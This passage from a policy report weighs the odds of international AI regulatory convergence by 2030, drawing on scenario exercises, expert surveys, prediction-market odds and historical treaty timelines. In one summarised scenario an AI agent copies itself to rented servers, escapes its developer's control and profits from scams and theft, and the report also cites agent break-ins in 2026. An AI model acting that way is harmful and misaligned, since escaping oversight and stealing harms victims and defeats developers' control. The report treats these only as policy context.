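| CIGI | One-day workshop with about 30 participants | Capability, controllability, number of leading developers | Recommended as a response, not assumed |

The British exercise scores five scenarios from 1 to 5 for global co-operation. Only Augmented Growth, which scores 5, has shared safety standards; the others score 3, 2, 1 and 1. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents push allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, which include the United States, to agree on standards for the most capable systems. Other countries comply only partly, and compliance is hard to check. This is closer to a recognition group than to a binding minimum. The ends of each scale mark the plausible extremes for 2030, so the office seems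 to think partly obeyed standards are about the most anyone could expect by then.

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, so one scenario in five does not mean a 20 per cent chance. It added Augmented Growth partly to balance risks with opportunities. It also left out anything the British government might do, including a successful Manchester Compact, so that officials could test their own policies against the scenarios.

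The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it. One of its nine yes-or-no questions is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, adopt a binding agreement that restricts development above some threshold. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. Half of them include the agreement simply because each question has two possible answers, so that share is not evidence of how likely the agreement is.

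Its most relevant story, Diplomacy, begins with an AI agent that copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly from scams and theft. By early 2029, the United States and China have agreed to stop their companies from releasing more capable models. In one ending, the two countries enter a licensing treaty with the EU and dozens of other countries in 2031, with audits and inspections. In the other, both governments start loosening their deal that year.

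Real events make the first part of this story look optimistic. In 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal, and governments responded with non-binding declarations. The fictional agent is more frightening because it escapes its developer's control and steals money, but an incident of that size still might not be enough to make regulators converge.

Another ending from the same exercise involves no treaty. Criminals misuse an open-weight model, and in 2028 the United States, the EU and China each rush through matching bans on publishing the largest models. That seems a more natural route to convergence for governments that distrust one another, although it would cover only one duty.

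CIGI's workshop chose scenarios that involve neglected security risks, so most are extreme, and its advice is more useful here than the scenarios themselves. If the leading AI powers won't co-operate yet, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to start building agreements that those powers could join later. In this report's terms, the recognition group would come first.

The OECD has since published a second set of four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) finds too little evidence to rule out any of them. Faster progress would leave regulators less time, but it wouldn't necessarily determine whether they co-operate. Two of the British scenarios have the same capability score but opposite scores for co-operation, 5 and 1.

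Counting how many exercises include common rules would also count some people twice. Cass-Beggs, da Mota, Hobbs and Docherty all advised the Centre for Future Generations on its scenarios, and Cass-Beggs used to run strategic foresight at the OECD.

### What forecasters have been asked

The closest thing to a forecast of the binding common minimum is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* reports 362 responses from between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Experts scored out of 100 how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, where full coherence meant that all major countries follow common, enforced rules. The median score was 29, and more than 80 per cent of respondents gave a score below 50.

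A score of 29 does not mean a 29 per cent chance, because someone certain that the world will end up with weak, patchy rules could give the same answer as someone who expects either a full treaty or nothing. Of the respondents who gave their location, 84 per cent were in North America, so the survey mostly reflects North American views. It also closed before the July incidents and the autumn declarations. Respondents thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely catalyst for a binding agreement among many countries.

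The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives probabilities for a narrower event, in which the United States, the UK or the EU restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of this happening by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models had already been released. A restriction that did count would show that one regulator had real power, but not that several agreed.

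Other forecasts come from Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, and Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money. Two Metaculus questions on the United States and China are nearly the same. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) resolves as yes only if both countries are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, while Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only that both have signed one. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* lists odds for the first question from a slightly later date.

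Forecasters have paid more attention to US law. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) is a side bet that gives the odds of a federal mandate for safety checks. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) covers the power to block a frontier model. To resolve yes, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* needs only one new safety requirement on a private company, while its *Will the US implement testing and evaluation requirements for frontier AI models* needs both testing and independent audits.

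| Event | Source | Date of odds | Forecasters | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China are party to an AI treaty | Metaculus | July 2025 | Not given | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| Same | Metaculus | August 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| US and China sign an AI treaty | Metaculus | January 2025 | 19 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |
| US mandates safety checks before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus | August 2025 | Not given | 35% |
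| US government can veto frontier deployment before 2028 | Metaculus | August 2025 | 72 | 10% |
| New US safety requirement in 2026 | Manifold | May 2026 | 34 | 26% |
| US requires testing and audits by 2028 | Manifold | December 2025 | About 6 | 82% |

Forecasters gave probabilities of 35 and 19 per cent for 2030 on the two treaty questions. A government can sign a treaty and never ratify it, which justifies some of the gap. But the figures are also from six months apart, and with about 20 forecasters, a few people can change the result a lot.

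The 82 per cent is hard to take seriously. About six people had traded in that market, and the probability for a requirement for testing plus audits was more than twice that for a federal safety check of any kind, even though the requirement is the narrower event.

We can't infer the odds of convergence from the odds of a treaty, because the United States and China could enforce the same duties under their own laws without one, or join a treaty that monitors data centres but doesn't cover testing. The Metaculus figures are also from before Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, and the Senate has since drafted a bill that would let the US government block unsafe models. The odds of a US mandate are probably higher now. We found no forecasts of whether a new international AI body will be created or whether one regulator will accept another's test report.

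### Conditions that someone could check

A forecast needs an event that people can later agree did or did not happen. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* is a good model. To count, a bill had to pass both chambers of Congress by a set date, become law, name AI explicitly and create binding requirements.

The recognition group could have three conditions, all due by 31 December 2030:

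1. At least three jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, have laws in force that require frontier developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and to report serious incidents.
2. A law or a signed agreement lets each of those regulators accept the others' test reports.
3. At least one of them has published a decision accepting a foreign report in place of its own test.

The EU clearly meets its part of the first condition today. The third is the hardest to fake, because a regulator has to allow a real model onto the market based on another regulator's evidence.

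The binding common minimum still depends on four conditions: the United States enforces it, China enforces it, nearly all the other important jurisdictions enforce it, and they all use the same threshold. A single disaster could bring about all four, so multiplying their separate probabilities would be misleading.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a rough idea of how likely a disaster is. The median expert put a 62 per cent chance on AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15 per cent by 2031. Suppose each of the four conditions has an 80 per cent chance after a disaster and a 20 per cent chance without one. Each then has an overall chance of 29 per cent, and multiplying four of those gives 0.7 per cent. The correct calculation treats the two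 cases separately:

$$0.15 \times 0.8^4 + 0.85 \times 0.2^4 \approx 0.063$$

The total is about 6 per cent, nine times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the disaster. The 80 per cent is a made-up figure, and a generous one, because 50 deaths in one country might not prompt the others to act, and even COVID-19 led to weak rules. Replacing it with 50 per cent lowers the total to about 1 per cent.

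Multiplying the probabilities for each country can also make convergence look too likely. Congress might pass a strict law because it fears China, and that same fear could make it harder for the two countries to agree on a shared threshold. If the United States and China each have a 40 per cent chance of enforcing the duties, and the two chances are independent, there is a 16 per cent chance that both do. If China enforces them in only one in ten of the cases where the United States does, the chance is 4 per cent.

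### How long other rules took

As another check, the table shows how long older regimes took to get from the first serious talks to the first working rules. Some of the starting dates are debatable.

| Regime | First talks | Agreed | Working | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting foreign chemical tests (OECD) | 1977 | 1981 | 1981 | 4 |
| Bank capital after the financial crisis (Basel III) | 2008 | 2010 | 2013 | 5 |
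| Ozone-depleting gases (Montreal Protocol) | 1982 | 1987 | 1989 | 7 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1961 | 1968 | 1970 | 9 |
| Common format for drug applications | 1990 | 2000 | 2003 | 13 |
| First bank capital accord (Basel I) | 1974 | 1988 | 1992 | 18 |
| US and EU accept each other's drug factory inspections | Mid-1990s | 1998 | 2017 | Over 20 |

The seven regimes took a median of nine years from the start of talks to begin working. If talks on frontier AI began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the same pace would put a working regime in late 2032. Three of the seven were working within seven years, which for AI would mean by late 2030.

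Three in seven is too optimistic an estimate, though, because the table contains only successes. Governments spent more than six years negotiating checks on compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Even an agreement that takes effect may lack important members for years. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect.

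Only the first and last rows involve accepting foreign evidence, as a recognition group must. Chemical regulators managed it quickly by agreeing on test methods and laboratory standards. The United States and the EU signed their deal on factory inspections in 1998, but it didn't begin working until 2017 because each side first had to satisfy itself that the other's inspectors were good enough. AI regulators have few agreed test methods and little experience of one another's work, so for now they look more like the slow case. That is the main reason to put the chance of a recognition group nearer one in four than three in seven.

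AI is advancing so quickly that these timetables could prove too slow. According to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. This pace gives governments new reasons to act far more often than banking or chemicals did. Some have moved fast. California had a law in force about 15 months after its governor vetoed an earlier bill. Britain refused to sign the joint text at the 2025 AI summit, then signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026.

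The same speed could make the timetables too optimistic, because what regulators are trying to define keeps changing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report. Ten countries would also have to agree with each other, whereas the US was acting alone and already had a statute.

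On balance, rapid AI progress probably helps the recognition group more than the binding minimum. Two willing regulators can sign a narrow agreement on one kind of test and extend it later. Faster progress does not lead the US and Chinese governments to trust each other's laboratories, and may well reduce that trust.

### Dates and signs to watch

Several decisions and deadlines fall in 2027:

- **January:** New York's RAISE Act takes effect. A new US Congress also sits, and any AI bill that the old one has not passed must start again.
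- **August:** The EU's duties begin to apply to general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025.
- **During the year:** Britain chairs the G20 and seeks its Manchester Compact, while the United States chairs the G7. Australia may also pass its first AI safety law.

Britain's presidency is the best scheduled test of whether diplomacy can produce convergence. A compact signed by both the United States and China would, by itself, be little evidence that it can. The compact would matter much more if it set a date for national laws, named a test method or let regulators accept each other's reports.

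In the United States, courts could matter as much as Congress. State of AI Report's *Federal vs State AI Regulation* (2026) lists the first lawsuits from the federal task force set up to challenge state AI laws as a development to watch, with California's frontier law as a possible target. A federal statute that overrides the state laws would make those lawsuits irrelevant. If the statute contained a real testing duty, it would also help convergence, because foreign regulators would then have a single American counterpart.

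Drafts and leaks are poor signs of convergence. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a mandatory testing order that officials were considering in May 2026, but the order that came out in June set up a voluntary scheme. Mandatory testing can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology examines a proposed US framework in which the government must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may release a model if the evaluators miss their deadline. How much the framework constrained developers would depend on how many evaluators the government hired.

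One sign of a binding minimum would be a text something like the deal with China that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, it would require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release and limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. So far it is one executive's idea, and neither government has adopted it.

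| Version | Signs that it is arriving | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common wording | Most of the G20 signs a compact without duties or penalties. | Rival blocs issue texts with conflicting definitions, or governments stop signing joint texts. |
| Recognition group | A regulator publishes a decision accepting a foreign test report. Two or more jurisdictions bring the same incident form into force and forward reports to each other. A new law, perhaps Australia's, includes a recognition clause. | New laws insist on a local laboratory. Washington cuts foreign testing institutes off from American models. A court or Congress removes the state laws and nothing replaces them. |
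| Binding common minimum | Congress passes a testing duty and pays for enough evaluators. China requires tests for weapons and cyber abilities before release. The two governments agree on a method and a right to recheck results. | Congress overrides the states without imposing duties of its own. Either government bans the other's models. A military crisis breaks out between them. |
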